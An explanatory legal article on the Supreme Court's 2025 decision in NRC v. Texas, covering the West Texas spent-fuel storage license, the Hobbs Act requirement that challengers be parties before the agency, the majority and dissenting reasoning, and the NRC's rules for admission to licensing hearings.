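# NRC v. Texas (2025) and the rule that challengers must join a licensing proceeding before going to court

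## The dispute over a nuclear waste store in West Texas

*Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, 605 U.S. 665 (2025), is a United States Supreme Court decision about who may challenge a federal license in court. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, or the Commission), which licenses civilian nuclear plants and materials, had allowed a private company to store used reactor fuel in Andrews County, Texas. The State of Texas and a West Texas landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, asked a federal appeals court to cancel the license, and won. On June 18, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed by 6 votes to 3. The majority held that only a party to the Commission's licensing proceeding may ask a court to review the result, and that neither challenger had been a party.

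That rule comes from the Hobbs Act of 1950, which also covers certain orders of other agencies. Congress could use the same wording in a new licensing scheme, such as the licenses that some bills have proposed for the most capable AI models.

### Why spent fuel has no permanent home

Spent nuclear fuel is the used fuel that operators remove from power reactors. They first store it in pools of water and often move it later to dry casks of steel and concrete. Because it remains dangerous, it must be kept away from the environment for up to a million years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, counted about 86,000 metric tons at 75 operating or closed plants in 33 states, with about 2,000 tons added each year. By July 2026 the total had passed 95,000 tons, according to *Five states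 selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026).

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, industry was commonly expected to reprocess spent fuel and use it again. But the reprocessing business had collapsed by the 1970s, and spent fuel piled up. Congress responded with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which put the Department of Energy in charge of building an underground repository. In 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site, with an opening date of January 31, 1998. Nevada fought the project, funding ran out after the government had spent more than $15 billion, and the Obama administration suspended the work. The first Trump administration asked for funds to revive it three years in a row, and Congress refused each time. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of August 2026, Yucca Mountain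 was still the only site where the law allows permanent disposal, and it still had no funding.

The Department of Energy has since asked for volunteers. In January 2026 it invited states to host what it calls Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses, sites for making, reprocessing and possibly disposing of nuclear fuel. It received 28 applications from 26 states and named five contenders in July, according to its *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). The five agreed to take waste from around the country in exchange for federal help with nuclear development and jobs, the Associated Press reported in *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026). News came on December 3, 2026 that Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma would begin drafting host agreements, which Patel (2026) covered in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma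 to Host-Agreement Talks*. A draft agreement is still far from a repository, and most of the fuel remains at the plants that used it.

### What the company wanted to build

Private firms saw a business in collecting spent fuel from many plants and storing it at one "interim" site until the government opened a permanent repository. The Commission had written regulations for such sites in 1980, and in 2006 it licensed one, Private Fuel Storage, which was never built.

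The West Texas project began with Waste Control Specialists, a company that already ran a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste in Andrews County, near the New Mexico border. The project had early support in Texas. In a March 2014 letter reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), Governor Rick Perry told the leaders of the state legislature that Texas had "no choice but to begin looking for a safe and secure solution" of its own. He complained that Texans had paid more than $700 million toward a federal solution that did not exist. In January 2015 the governing body of Andrews County, which was collecting five percent of the existing site's gross receipts, passed a resolution supporting a spent fuel store and called on the state to help.

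On April 28, 2016, Waste Control Specialists applied to the Commission to store 5,000 metric tons of waste in dry casks for 40 years. The waste was mainly fuel from reactors that had already shut down, and the aim was to free the old plant sites for other uses. The company later suspended the application. In June 2018, Interim Storage Partners (ISP), a new joint venture between Waste Control Specialists and the nuclear company Orano, took over the project and filed what a trade report reprinted in Crosswind PR's *Daily News Clips* (2018) called a slightly updated version of the application.

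The license allows ISP to store up to 5,000 tons for a renewable term of 40 years. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in his Supreme Court dissent, described the application as one for "at least" 5,000 tons. ISP had announced plans for seven further phases that would bring the site to 40,000 tons. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues License to Interim Storage Partners* (2021), each of these phases would need a license amendment, with new safety and environmental reviews.

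The objections were largely about the site's location. It lies in the Permian Basin, the most productive oilfield in the world, above aquifers that supply dozens of counties. The nearest nuclear power plant is more than 300 miles away and most reactors are more than 1,000 miles away, so nearly all the fuel would have to travel a long way. Fasken grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the same basin.

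### The legal terms

A license here is an agency's permission to do something otherwise illegal. The Atomic Energy Act generally bars private companies from possessing nuclear materials without one.

Agencies act mainly through rulemaking and adjudication, and the difference matters in this case. In a rulemaking, an agency sets general rules for everyone in a certain position, usually after publishing a proposal and inviting public comments. In an adjudication, it decides a particular case, somewhat as a court does, by applying existing rules to one applicant's facts. The Commission issued its 1980 regulations on fuel stores through a rulemaking. The majority considered the Commission's decision on ISP's application an adjudication, but Gorsuch doubted that the label fit.

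An adjudication of this kind ends in a final order granting or refusing the license. Under the Hobbs Act, someone who objects to the order has 60 days to file a petition for review directly with a federal court of appeals, instead of starting an ordinary lawsuit before a trial judge. If the court finds the order unlawful, it can vacate (cancel) it.

Any challenger in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and the court can remedy. A rancher who fears contamination next door may have standing, but merely disliking nuclear power is not enough. The Hobbs Act also requires anyone petitioning the court of appeals to be a "party aggrieved" by the order. The Supreme Court decided the case on this requirement rather than on standing, and read it to mean someone whom the order harms and who was also a party before the agency. An outsider usually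 becomes a party by intervening, which means gaining admission to a proceeding that someone else began.

### Three tracks to one license

The Commission handled ISP's application on three tracks. All three contributed to a single decision, but outsiders could do very different things on each.

In the safety review, NRC staff checked the site, the design of the structures and the company's operating plans against the Commission's regulations for fuel stores. Such a review is mostly a technical exchange between the staff and the applicant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interim Storage Partners, LLC; WCS Consolidated Interim Storage Facility* (2021), the official notice of the license, lists more than twenty sets of answers and supplements that ISP submitted between 2018 and 2021. The staff's final safety report was 366 pages long by Gorsuch's count.

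The environmental review was far more open, because anyone could comment without first proving an injury. Before a major decision like this one, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), a study of the likely environmental effects and the alternatives, and must publish a draft for public comment. The alternatives here included a government-owned store, other locations, and not building the store. The final EIS ran to 684 pages, of which 173 summarized and answered public comments. In it, the staff recommended issuing the license, subject to the outcome of the safety review.

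The remaining track was the hearing. Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2239) entitles "any person whose interest may be affected" to request one and to be admitted as a party. If nobody requests one, there may be no hearing. Requests go to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel within the agency, and the losing side can appeal to the commissioners. The Commission's rules require a would-be intervenor to show an interest and to put forward at least one contention, a specific and supported objection to the application.

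Four groups of petitioners asked to intervene in ISP's licensing proceeding, and the board admitted only one contention, which concerned information missing from the application. After ISP supplied the information, the board dismissed the contention as moot and closed the proceeding. On appeal, the commissioners agreed with the board except on one new contention, which they sent back and the board then dismissed. No outsider had an objection pending in the hearing when the NRC issued the license.

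### From the petition to intervene to the Supreme Court

After ISP revived the application in 2018, the Commission published a notice inviting people with an affected interest to request a hearing. Fasken was among those who petitioned to intervene, and it also moved to dismiss the whole proceeding. It raised possible contamination and harm to endangered species, among other things. The board heard two days of oral argument on the various petitions and ruled in 2019. It accepted that the license might affect Fasken's interests but found that the company had offered no admissible contention. Fasken appealed to the commissioners and filed new motions, but lost every time. It then challenged the refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against it in a short unpublished order on January 25, 2023. Fasken did not ask the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case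 or the Supreme Court to review it.

Texas never tried to intervene, but it did comment on the draft EIS, which the Commission published in May 2020. On November 3 of that year, the governor and the state's environmental agency both sent in objections. Greg Abbott, who had succeeded Perry as governor, wrote that it would be dangerous to keep spent fuel on a concrete pad in the middle of the oilfield, warned of accidents and terrorism, and asked the Commission to refuse the license. The agency complained that the Commission had done too little to stop a temporary store from becoming permanent. In six years, the state's official position had moved from looking for a Texas solution to opposing the one proposed. Fasken also submitted long comments on November 3. The NRC staff answered these comments in the final EIS of July 2021 but were not persuaded.

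The Commission issued the license on September 13, 2021. Texas and Fasken petitioned for review in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, and argued that Congress had never given the Commission power to license a private store away from a reactor. For a time, the D.C. Circuit was considering whether Fasken should have been a party to the licensing proceeding while the Fifth Circuit considered the license itself.

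On August 25, 2023, the Fifth Circuit agreed with the challengers that the license was unlawful and vacated it. The court held that they could sue whether or not they had been parties to the licensing proceeding, because they accused the Commission of acting entirely outside its powers. The Commission asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, but they declined by 9 votes to 7 on March 14, 2024.

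The Commission and ISP both petitioned the Supreme Court. The justices agreed on October 4, 2024 to hear the two cases together and heard argument on March 5, 2025 (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission, et al., Petitioners v. Texas, et al.*, 2024). Idaho, Utah and Oklahoma were among the states that filed briefs supporting Texas in January 2025, and in July 2026 all three were on the Department of Energy's list of volunteers to take spent fuel. These positions can be reconciled, since a state may accept waste on terms it has negotiated and still object to a federal agency licensing a private store over a governor's protest.

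Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. The vote did not follow the Court's usual division between conservatives and liberals. The majority held that only the applicant or someone who has successfully intervened is a party to a Commission licensing proceeding. Fasken had tried to intervene and failed, Texas had not tried, and commenting on a draft environmental impact statement did not make either of them a party. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit and sent the cases back with instructions to "deny or dismiss" the petitions for review.

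The Commission said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Supreme Court nixes Texas' challenge of nuclear waste license* that the ruling "upholds" ISP's license. The ruling did leave the license in place, but the majority expressly declined to decide whether the Commission had the power to issue it. The Fifth Circuit followed the Supreme Court's instruction and dismissed the petition on September 22, 2025. In its two-page opinion, *State of Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the court insisted that it had "faithfully applied" its own precedent the first time.

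## "Person aggrieved" and "party aggrieved"

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) gave a general right to sue to any "person" aggrieved by a federal agency's action. The Hobbs Act, passed four years later, gave the right to challenge certain agency orders to any "party" aggrieved. Texas and Fasken lost because the Supreme Court held that neither had been a party to the licensing proceeding. The justices disagreed on that point, but none disputed that the license aggrieved both challengers, since the fuel would be stored in Texas and near Fasken's land.

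### What each phrase requires

"Aggrieved" means much the same in both statutes. Courts apply the usual test of standing and also ask whether the challenger's interest is arguably one that Congress meant to protect or regulate in the statute at issue (the "zone of interests" test). Anyone who meets both conditions is a person aggrieved, but a party aggrieved must also have been a party to the agency's proceeding.

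Being a party to a proceeding doesn't by itself make someone aggrieved. A Justice Department brief defended a ruling against landowners who had taken part in a railroad proceeding and then went to court. The landowners lost because they were outside the zone of interests of the provision they relied on, which protected independent coal companies from unfair competition. They neither mined coal nor competed with the railroad.

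Someone who is aggrieved but was never a party cannot simply sue under the APA instead. The Hobbs Act gives the courts of appeals "exclusive jurisdiction" over the validity of the orders it lists (28 U.S.C. § 2342). The Act is the ordinary way to challenge those orders in court, and only a party can use it.

### The majority's argument in steps

The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned roughly as follows:

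1. Congress wrote "party aggrieved" in the Hobbs Act, although it had written "person aggrieved" in the APA.
2. Congress had the APA in mind in 1950, so it chose the different word on purpose.
3. "Party" in the Hobbs Act therefore means a party before the agency.
4. Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act settles who is a party to a Commission licensing proceeding. Under it, the Commission "shall admit any such person as a party to such proceeding."
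5. Apart from the applicant, nobody becomes a party in any other way.
6. The Commission admitted neither Texas nor Fasken.

So neither could petition for review. Justice Gorsuch disputed only the claim that admission under Section 189 is the sole way to become a party. He noted that lower courts had "often assumed" that "party" means a party before the agency, and he wrote, "let us take it as given," so he reasoned from the first three premises without endorsing them. He also accepted that the Commission had kept Fasken out of the hearing, though he thought it had broken the law in doing so.

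### Where the reading of "party" comes from

The first three premises come from a case about annual reports. In 1981 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which then regulated railroads and trucking, proposed to shorten the reports it required from both industries. It opened a separate docket for each. Patrick Simmons commented in the railroad docket, and the Teamsters union commented in the trucking docket. Simmons then asked the D.C. Circuit to review both final rules.

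In *Simmons v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1983), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the trucking rule because Simmons had taken no part in that docket. Antonin Scalia, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion. The union had commented in that docket, but it asked to join the lawsuit too late, after the Hobbs Act's 60-day deadline.

Simmons had argued that "party aggrieved" should mean the same as "person aggrieved." Any other reading, he said, created a "club room" that sheltered agency rules from challenge. Scalia answered that Congress had the APA "prominently in mind" in 1950 and still picked a different word, so a court had to give that choice some effect by reading "party" as a party before the agency. Simmons had suggested that it meant a party to the court case, but that reading would exclude nobody, because anyone who files a petition is a party to the case.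 Scalia added that ordinary appeals work the same way, since normally only a party in the trial court can appeal, and that it was up to Congress to judge whether the policy was wise.

The logic is good, but the historical evidence is weaker than "prominently in mind" suggests. Scalia relied on a passage in both the House and Senate committee reports. The committees explained that agencies would now make proper records under the APA, so that courts could work from those records and avoid "going over the same ground twice." The passage shows that the drafters knew the APA and pictured parties building a record before the agency, but it doesn't explain why they wrote "party."

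Differences in statutory wording can also support a looser rule. In the Natural Gas Act of 1938, Congress gave review to a "party to a proceeding" aggrieved by an order. If every change of wording is deliberate, Congress might have meant to loosen that requirement when it used the shorter phrase "party aggrieved" in 1950. But this would not support the claim that being aggrieved is enough, because that reading would make the word "party" redundant. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the challengers did make that broad claim, and argued as a fallback that some form of participation should suffice.

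The majority adopted Scalia's reading. It cited four other courts of appeals that had agreed, including the Fifth Circuit in 1984, but no earlier Supreme Court decision on the point.

### Does taking part make someone a party?

Texas and Fasken's fallback argument was better. In ordinary English, a party to something can be anyone who takes part in it, and they cited dictionaries that define "party" as "participator" or "participant." By that definition, their comments and Fasken's attempt to intervene were enough to make them parties.

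The majority replied that Congress had been more specific in Section 189. A "person" with an affected interest asks for a hearing, and the Commission then admits that person "as a party." Participation and party status are therefore different under the statute. If sending the Commission a letter made someone a party, admission would still bring rights in the hearing, but it would no longer confer the party status that Congress attached to it.

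Texas answered that submitting a comment should be enough to make someone a party in both rulemakings and adjudications. Lower courts have long treated people who comment on a proposed rule as parties under the Hobbs Act, and the Act uses the same phrase for both kinds of proceeding. Scalia's opinion lends this argument some support, because he insisted that only the "clearest evidence" could justify reading the same text differently for different agencies.

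The majority dismissed this as a "lowest common denominator" approach. Its position is consistent with Scalia's if we separate what "party" means from what makes someone a party. "Winner" means the same in chess and in tennis, although people win the two games in different ways. Likewise, "party" can always mean a party before the agency, even though the steps for becoming one depend on the proceeding. A rulemaking usually has nothing to join, so outsiders take part by commenting, whereas Congress provided a formal step for joining a Commission licensing proceeding.

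At oral argument, Texas also argued that by inviting comments on its draft EIS, the Commission had in effect offered party status to those who replied. The majority compared such commenters to amici curiae, who file briefs in other people's cases and do not become parties even when a court has asked for their views.

The comparison between commenters and amici is fair but imperfect. A court may ignore an amicus brief, but an agency has to consider the comments on its draft EIS and give reasons for its conclusions. Commenters therefore have a stronger claim to an answer than amici do. That claim does not imply a right to appeal if they dislike the answer, and Texas could point to no text in which Congress had granted that right.

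### One proceeding or several

Gorsuch argued more carefully than Texas did. He started from Scalia's formula, under which petitioners must have been parties to "any proceedings before the agency preliminary to issuance of its order." The order here was the license, and the environmental review was one of the three tracks that led to it. The Commission incorporated the environmental impact statement by reference into the final license package. In his view, anyone who was a party to the environmental review was therefore a party to a proceeding that led to the order.

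He then had to show that commenting made someone a party to that review. He relied on a D.C. Circuit opinion, *Water Transport Association v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1987), in which Judge Spottswood Robinson wrote that the participation needed for party status varies with the formality of the proceeding. An environmental review proceeds by notice and comment, and the same court had accepted a commenter as a party in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018). On this view, Texas and Fasken became parties when they submitted their comments.

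Gorsuch also found support in the structure of Section 189. The hearing takes place "in" a licensing proceeding, so it is only part of that proceeding. The hearing may never happen, while the safety and environmental reviews always go ahead. He read the section as guaranteeing affected people at least one forum, and saw nothing in it that made the hearing the only route to party status.

The majority used the same distinction against Gorsuch's argument. Under Section 189, the Commission admits a person as a party "to such proceeding," and both sides agreed that "proceeding" means the entire licensing proceeding. Congress thus specified how an outsider becomes a party to the entire proceeding. Gorsuch's argument required that commenting on the draft EIS also make someone a party to it, but no provision gives a comment that effect.

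The majority has the better textual argument, though its conclusion goes further than the text. Section 189 requires the Commission to admit certain people as parties. It does not expressly bar anyone else from being a party, and the majority itself recognized the applicant as a party even though the clause does not mention applicants. The majority reasonably inferred that outsiders can become parties only through admission, since Congress described no other route for them, but Gorsuch was entitled to call this an inference.

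The lower-court cases support Gorsuch less than he suggested. Right after the sentence about formality, Robinson added that where participation requires intervention, courts will turn away people who did not seek it and people "who sought but were denied" it. Texas did not seek to intervene, and Fasken sought to but was denied. The D.C. Circuit in *ACA International* likewise limited its point to proceedings that people can take part in without intervening. Gorsuch could reply that only the hearing required intervention, since anyone could comment on the draft EIS. His argument would then depend on whether the environmental review was a separate proceeding.

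Scalia treated the railroad and trucking dockets as separate proceedings because each had its own notice, comments and final rule, and neither outcome depended on the other. By that standard, the environmental review of the Texas storage facility was part of a single licensing proceeding. It had its own comments, but it did not end in a separate license decision, and the NRC could not issue the license without it. This partly helps Gorsuch, because Texas, unlike Simmons, had sent its comments to the right place. But it does not explain why commenting, rather than admission, should make someone a party to that proceeding.

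In its fourth footnote, the majority offered a backup argument. It wrote that even if Section 189 were not exclusive, treating every interested commenter in an adjudication as a party would be "unprecedented," and that courts of appeals had refused to let litigants use environmental claims to get around an exclusive review statute. Gorsuch had a good answer to the second point. Texas and Fasken were trying to use the exclusive route, while the litigants in those cases had tried to sue outside it. On the first point, he conceded that commenting on an EIS "may not always be enough" but argued that it was enough here because of how the Commission structures its licensing.

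Gorsuch left the limit on who counts as a party vague. In *A Merits Non-Dodge*, published in The Regulatory Review two months after the ruling, Nabil Shaikh found the majority more convincing and complained that the dissent offered little clarity about which other routes to party status would count or how to limit them. Gorsuch's reading would have let every neighbor who submitted a comment go to court, but the need to show a grievance would still have excluded commenters with no stake in the license.

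Other commentators have also split. The Vermont law journal article *Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage Coming to an Oil Field Near You* (2026) argues that the Court read Section 189 too narrowly and should have allowed both challengers to sue. Haemer (2025), in *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste*, sided with the majority and expected the dissent to persuade few people, partly because the Supreme Court had just narrowed the role of environmental review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. That decision makes it harder to treat the EIS as central to a licensing decision, but it did not concern who counts as a party, so it cannot settle the argument about Section 189.

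### The presumption that courts can review agencies

For readers who found the text evenly balanced, Gorsuch also relied on the presumption that Congress wants courts to be able to review what agencies do. The Supreme Court required "clear and convincing evidence" to overcome this presumption in *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967) and called it "strong" in *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians* (1986). In *Kucana v. Holder* (2010), the Court added that it would not read a statute to let the executive branch remove cases from the courts unless Congress had clearly said so. Gorsuch saw no such clarity in the Hobbs Act or Section 189.

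The majority did not discuss any of the three cases. The closest it came to a reply was to say that someone the Commission refuses to admit to a proceeding can ask a court to review the refusal, as Fasken had done.

The presumption in favor of judicial review carries less weight here than in cases like *Bowen* and *Abbott Laboratories*, where the government argued that Congress had closed the courts to an entire kind of challenge. Congress plainly allowed challenges to Commission licenses, and the dispute is over who may bring them. The presumption does little to resolve that dispute, because Congress had to decide who could seek review, and the word "party" is some evidence of what it decided.

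*Kucana* is a closer match. The Attorney General had issued a regulation labeling a class of immigration decisions discretionary, and the government argued that the label put them beyond court review. The Court refused to let a regulation do that. Gorsuch saw the same danger in *Texas*, because the Commission writes the rules on who gets into its hearings and so influences who can later sue it. He compared this to "letting the fox guard the henhouse." Unlike in *Kucana*, though, the agency's control is incomplete, because a court can overturn a wrongful refusal to admit someone to a hearing. But if the admission rules are stricter than Congress intended, and a court upholds them, *Kucana* becomes a serious objection.

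### Harder cases

A company that comments on a rule proposed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can usually challenge the final version in court, because the D.C. Circuit has long treated such commenters as parties. In *ACA International*, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had only commented on a health care association's request to the FCC. The court let it challenge the outcome, though Rite Aid lost on the merits. The U.S. Supreme Court left that practice alone in 2025, writing that something less than intervention "may suffice" in rulemakings, without deciding the question. The comment must still be filed in the right docket, as Simmons illustrates.

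It is less certain who counts as a party in an informal adjudication. In the *Water Transport* case, the Southern Pacific Railroad had asked the ICC to let two freight contracts take effect before the end of a 30-day waiting period. The ICC provisionally agreed and gave objectors 15 days to protest. An association of water carriers protested, and the ICC considered and rejected its objections. Robinson held that protesting was enough to make the association a party, because the ICC had asked for protests and had not called for formal intervention. The association still lost, because Congress had passed the statute to free railroads to compete, not to protect water carriers. The Supreme Court majority acknowledged that less than intervention might "perhaps" be enough in "certain less-formal agency adjudications," so Robinson's approach survives for now.

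An agency may even tell people that petitions to intervene are unnecessary, as the Federal Power Commission did in a 1970s case that Scalia mentioned in a footnote. The Commission described its action as a mere policy statement. The D.C. Circuit held that the challengers did not have to file futile petitions and that asking the agency to reconsider was enough.

The invited protest in *Water Transport* was enough for party status, but the invited comments in *Texas* were not, because the NRC had also invited people to intervene. Under these cases, commenting by invitation makes someone a party only where no more formal way to participate was available.

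None of the opinions resolves what happens when an agency creates an intervention procedure by regulation, without a statute like Section 189 behind it. Robinson's rule would seem to require challengers to use the procedure. But the Supreme Court majority relied heavily on the text of the Atomic Energy Act, and *Kucana* gives courts some reason to hesitate before letting an agency's regulation have the same effect as a statute.

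### Which agencies the ruling reaches

The Hobbs Act does not cover federal agencies generally. Casemine, a legal research site, names the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the National Labor Relations Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Environmental Protection Agency as Hobbs Act agencies in Casemine's *Hobbs Act Party Status Clarified*. None of the four is in § 2342. The list there covers:

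- FCC orders that are reviewable under section 402(a) of the Communications Act
- certain orders of the Secretary of Agriculture
- specified rules and orders of the Secretary of Transportation and the Federal Maritime Commission
- orders of the former Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing work the NRC inherited, that are reviewable under Section 189
- rules and orders of the Surface Transportation Board, which took over from the ICC
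- final orders under section 812 of the Fair Housing Act
- certain actions on railroad safety

In the Hobbs Act, Congress listed kinds of decisions rather than whole agencies, so the Act can cover some of an agency's decisions but not others.

The ruling soon ended a second case about a nuclear waste storage site. Fasken and a group of Permian Basin landowners had challenged the license of another company, Holtec International, and the Supreme Court sent that case back for reconsideration in light of the Texas decision. On October 20, 2025, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in *Fasken Land and Minerals v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Texas decision was easy to apply because both cases involved the same agency, the same statute and one of the same challengers.

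The decision will be harder to apply to other agencies. The first half of the majority's argument interprets the Hobbs Act, so a challenger to a Surface Transportation Board order must also have been a party before the Board. The second half interprets Section 189, which applies only to the NRC. For another agency, a court would have to determine what makes someone a party from that agency's own statute and procedures, and commenting might well be enough.

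### How Congress has worded other statutes

When Congress writes a scheme of this kind, it decides both who may go to court and who may become a party before the agency. Statutes vary in how they word each choice.

| Statute | Key words | What they govern |
|---|---|---|
| APA | "person" aggrieved | Going to court |
| Hobbs Act | "party aggrieved" | Going to court |
| Bank Holding Company Act | "party aggrieved" | Going to court |
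| Natural Gas Act | "party to a proceeding" aggrieved | Going to court |
| Communications Act, section 402(b)(6) | any other "person" aggrieved or adversely affected | Going to court |
| Atomic Energy Act, Section 189 | "shall admit" | Becoming a party |
| Federal Power Act, section 308(a) | "may admit" | Becoming a party |

The Communications Act is the most useful comparison because it also concerns licenses. FCC decisions on broadcast station licenses fall under section 402(b), outside the Hobbs Act. That section lets the disappointed applicant appeal, and paragraph (6) extends the right to any other person whom the grant or denial aggrieves or adversely affects. Someone who was not a party must first ask the FCC to reconsider, under another section of the Act. A neighbor in Fasken's position could therefore have gone to court without being admitted to a hearing. Congress can evidently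 let outsiders challenge a licensing decision in court while still giving the agency a chance to answer them first.

The Federal Power Act differs from the Atomic Energy Act in how someone becomes a party. Section 308(a) provides that the energy regulator "may admit as a party" an interested state, a competitor, or anyone whose participation may be in the public interest. Another Justice Department brief described becoming a party under the regulator's rules as the way to "acquire the right to seek administrative and judicial review," so the regulator has some discretion over who gets that right. In Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, Congress wrote "shall" and mentioned only an interest that the proceeding may affect. That rule is generous by itself, but the Commission's regulations narrow it by also requiring an admissible contention.

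## What it takes to be admitted to an NRC hearing

Fasken did not get into the hearing because it lacked an admissible contention. That requirement comes from the Commission's regulation, 10 CFR 2.309, not from the text of Section 189. A neighbor can usually show an affected interest, but writing an admissible contention is much harder.

The regulation is part of the rules for all contested NRC licensing hearings, published online as eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*. The Commission rewrote many of these rules in 2026, and the new version applies to hearings announced on or after December 3, 2026. The tests for admission barely changed, although the schedule changed a great deal.

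### Notice and deadline

Once NRC staff accept an application for review, the Commission publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice describes the request and sets a deadline for petitions to intervene. The deadline binds everyone, including people who never read the Federal Register. ISP's notice appeared on August 29, 2018 and gave outsiders 60 days, the usual period under the old rules.

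When filed, the petition must prove standing and set out every contention in full, with the supporting documents and expert statements. Under the old rules, the applicant and the NRC staff then had 25 days to answer, and the petitioner had seven days to reply but could not add new grounds in the reply. Anyone who files after the deadline must show good cause by relying on information that is new and materially different from what was available before, and by filing promptly once it appears.

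People who only want to speak can ask to make a "limited appearance" statement to the judges. The statement is not evidence and does not make the speaker a party.

### Standing and distance

The NRC applies the federal courts' test for standing but makes it easy to meet in reactor cases. It presumes that an accident could affect people who live, work or regularly spend time within about 50 miles of a proposed plant, so they need not explain how radiation would reach them. For spent fuel storage sites, the NRC sets no fixed distance. The presumption applies only if the activity has an obvious potential to harm people off the site, and the distance it covers depends on the kind and amount of material. Fuel in dry casks no longer sustains a chain reaction, and the casks have no high-pressure cooling system that could drive radioactive material into the air. Someone who lives 40 miles from a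 storage site therefore has a weaker claim to standing than someone who lives 40 miles from a reactor.

Licensing boards have generally refused standing to people whose only claim is that they live along a route the fuel might take. For a project like ISP's, most people living along the fuel's route therefore could not join the hearing.

To show standing, an organization can rely on an injury to itself or name a member who would have standing and has authorized it to act. The old rules also allowed "discretionary intervention" by a petitioner without standing who could help the judges build a sound record, but only after another petitioner had shown standing and won admission of a contention.

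### What a contention must contain

Section 2.309(f)(1) sets six requirements for every contention, and a seventh that applies only shortly before certain new reactors start up. Governor Abbott's comment on the draft EIS, about a concrete pad in the middle of an oilfield, was general, which is allowed for comments. If Texas had filed the same objection as a contention, it would almost certainly have been rejected under the six requirements.

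As a hypothetical example, suppose that the applicant's safety report left out six gas wells within a mile of the pad, and that a petroleum engineer had calculated that a fire at one of them would heat the casks beyond their design limit. A contention that identified the omission and included the engineer's calculation would probably be admitted.

| Requirement | Hypothetical contention about the wells | General objection to the oilfield site |
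|---|---|---|
| State a specific issue of law or fact | The hazard analysis omits six wells | Storage in an oilfield is dangerous |
| Briefly explain the basis | A well fire could overheat the casks | Accidents and terrorism are possible |
| Stay within the scope of the proceeding | It concerns the safety of this site | It concerns this site, but also national waste policy |
| Show that the issue is material to a finding the NRC must make | 10 CFR 72.94 makes applicants examine nearby activities that might endanger the store | It names no finding that would come out differently |
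| Give supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | The engineer's statement and state well records | None |
| Show a genuine dispute, citing the disputed part of the application | It cites the section on nearby industry and identifies the gap | It disputes no passage |

A contention must meet all six requirements to be admitted. The petitioner doesn't have to prove the case at this stage, because the hearing is where the judges decide whether, for example, an engineer's calculation is right. But the judges will not supply missing support, and an expert opinion that only states a conclusion does not count as support.

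The mention of terrorism would also have conflicted with the Commission's position that environmental law does not require it to study terrorist attacks on a plant or fuel store. The Commission makes an exception only for the western states of the Ninth Circuit, where the appeals court ruled otherwise in 2006, and this does not cover Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit.

Petitioners also may not challenge the Commission's regulations in a licensing hearing unless they obtain a waiver, which requires special circumstances. This restriction would have hurt Texas's other main objection, that temporary storage might become permanent. In 2014 the Commission adopted a rule that settles, for all sites, the environmental effects of storing fuel after a license expires. A contention about those effects at the Andrews County site would have looked like a challenge to that rule.

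Until 1989, a petitioner could often gain admission to a hearing with little more than a topic and then look for evidence during the case. The Commission tightened the test that year and has since called the contention rule "strict by design." Petitioners have gone to court over whether Section 189 permits so strict a test.

Two kinds of contention are easier to support than the rest. One raises a pure question of law, which needs no expert. The other, a contention of omission, identifies something missing from the application. The petitioner must explain why the law requires the missing material, but needs no evidence about what it would have shown. But the applicant can end the dispute by supplying the material.

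### Who decides

An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board normally has three judges, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, such as nuclear engineers or geologists. The board decides who has standing and which contentions to admit, and later holds a hearing on those contentions. Most NRC hearings are less formal than court proceedings, with written testimony and judges asking most of the questions.

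Under the NRC's definition in the eCFR, a licensing proceeding becomes contested when a petition to intervene against the application succeeds or when the NRC staff and the applicant are in dispute.

A petitioner can appeal to the commissioners at once if the board rejects its petition entirely, and an applicant can do so if it argues that the board should have rejected the petition entirely. The commissioners generally defer to the board's rulings on standing and contentions unless the board made a legal error or abused its discretion.

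### Special terms for a host state

A state, local government or federally recognized tribe need not prove standing if the proceeding is about a reactor or a similar "production or utilization facility" within its borders. A spent fuel storage facility is not in that category, so Texas would have had to show an interest in the ISP license, which it could easily have done. Like any other petitioner, a host state must also offer an admissible contention to become a party.

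The other concession lets an interested state take part in a hearing, if one is held, without becoming a party. The state may introduce evidence, question witnesses where the parties can, and advise the Commission without taking a side. It may also ask the commissioners to review the board's decision on the contentions it took part in.

This second route would have done little for Texas. A state can use it only when another petitioner has obtained a hearing, and no contention against ISP ever reached an evidentiary hearing. The regulation also describes a state that takes this route as one that "has not been admitted as a party." Under the Supreme Court's reading, that state probably could not challenge the license in court, even though Congress required the Commission to let states take part in this way.

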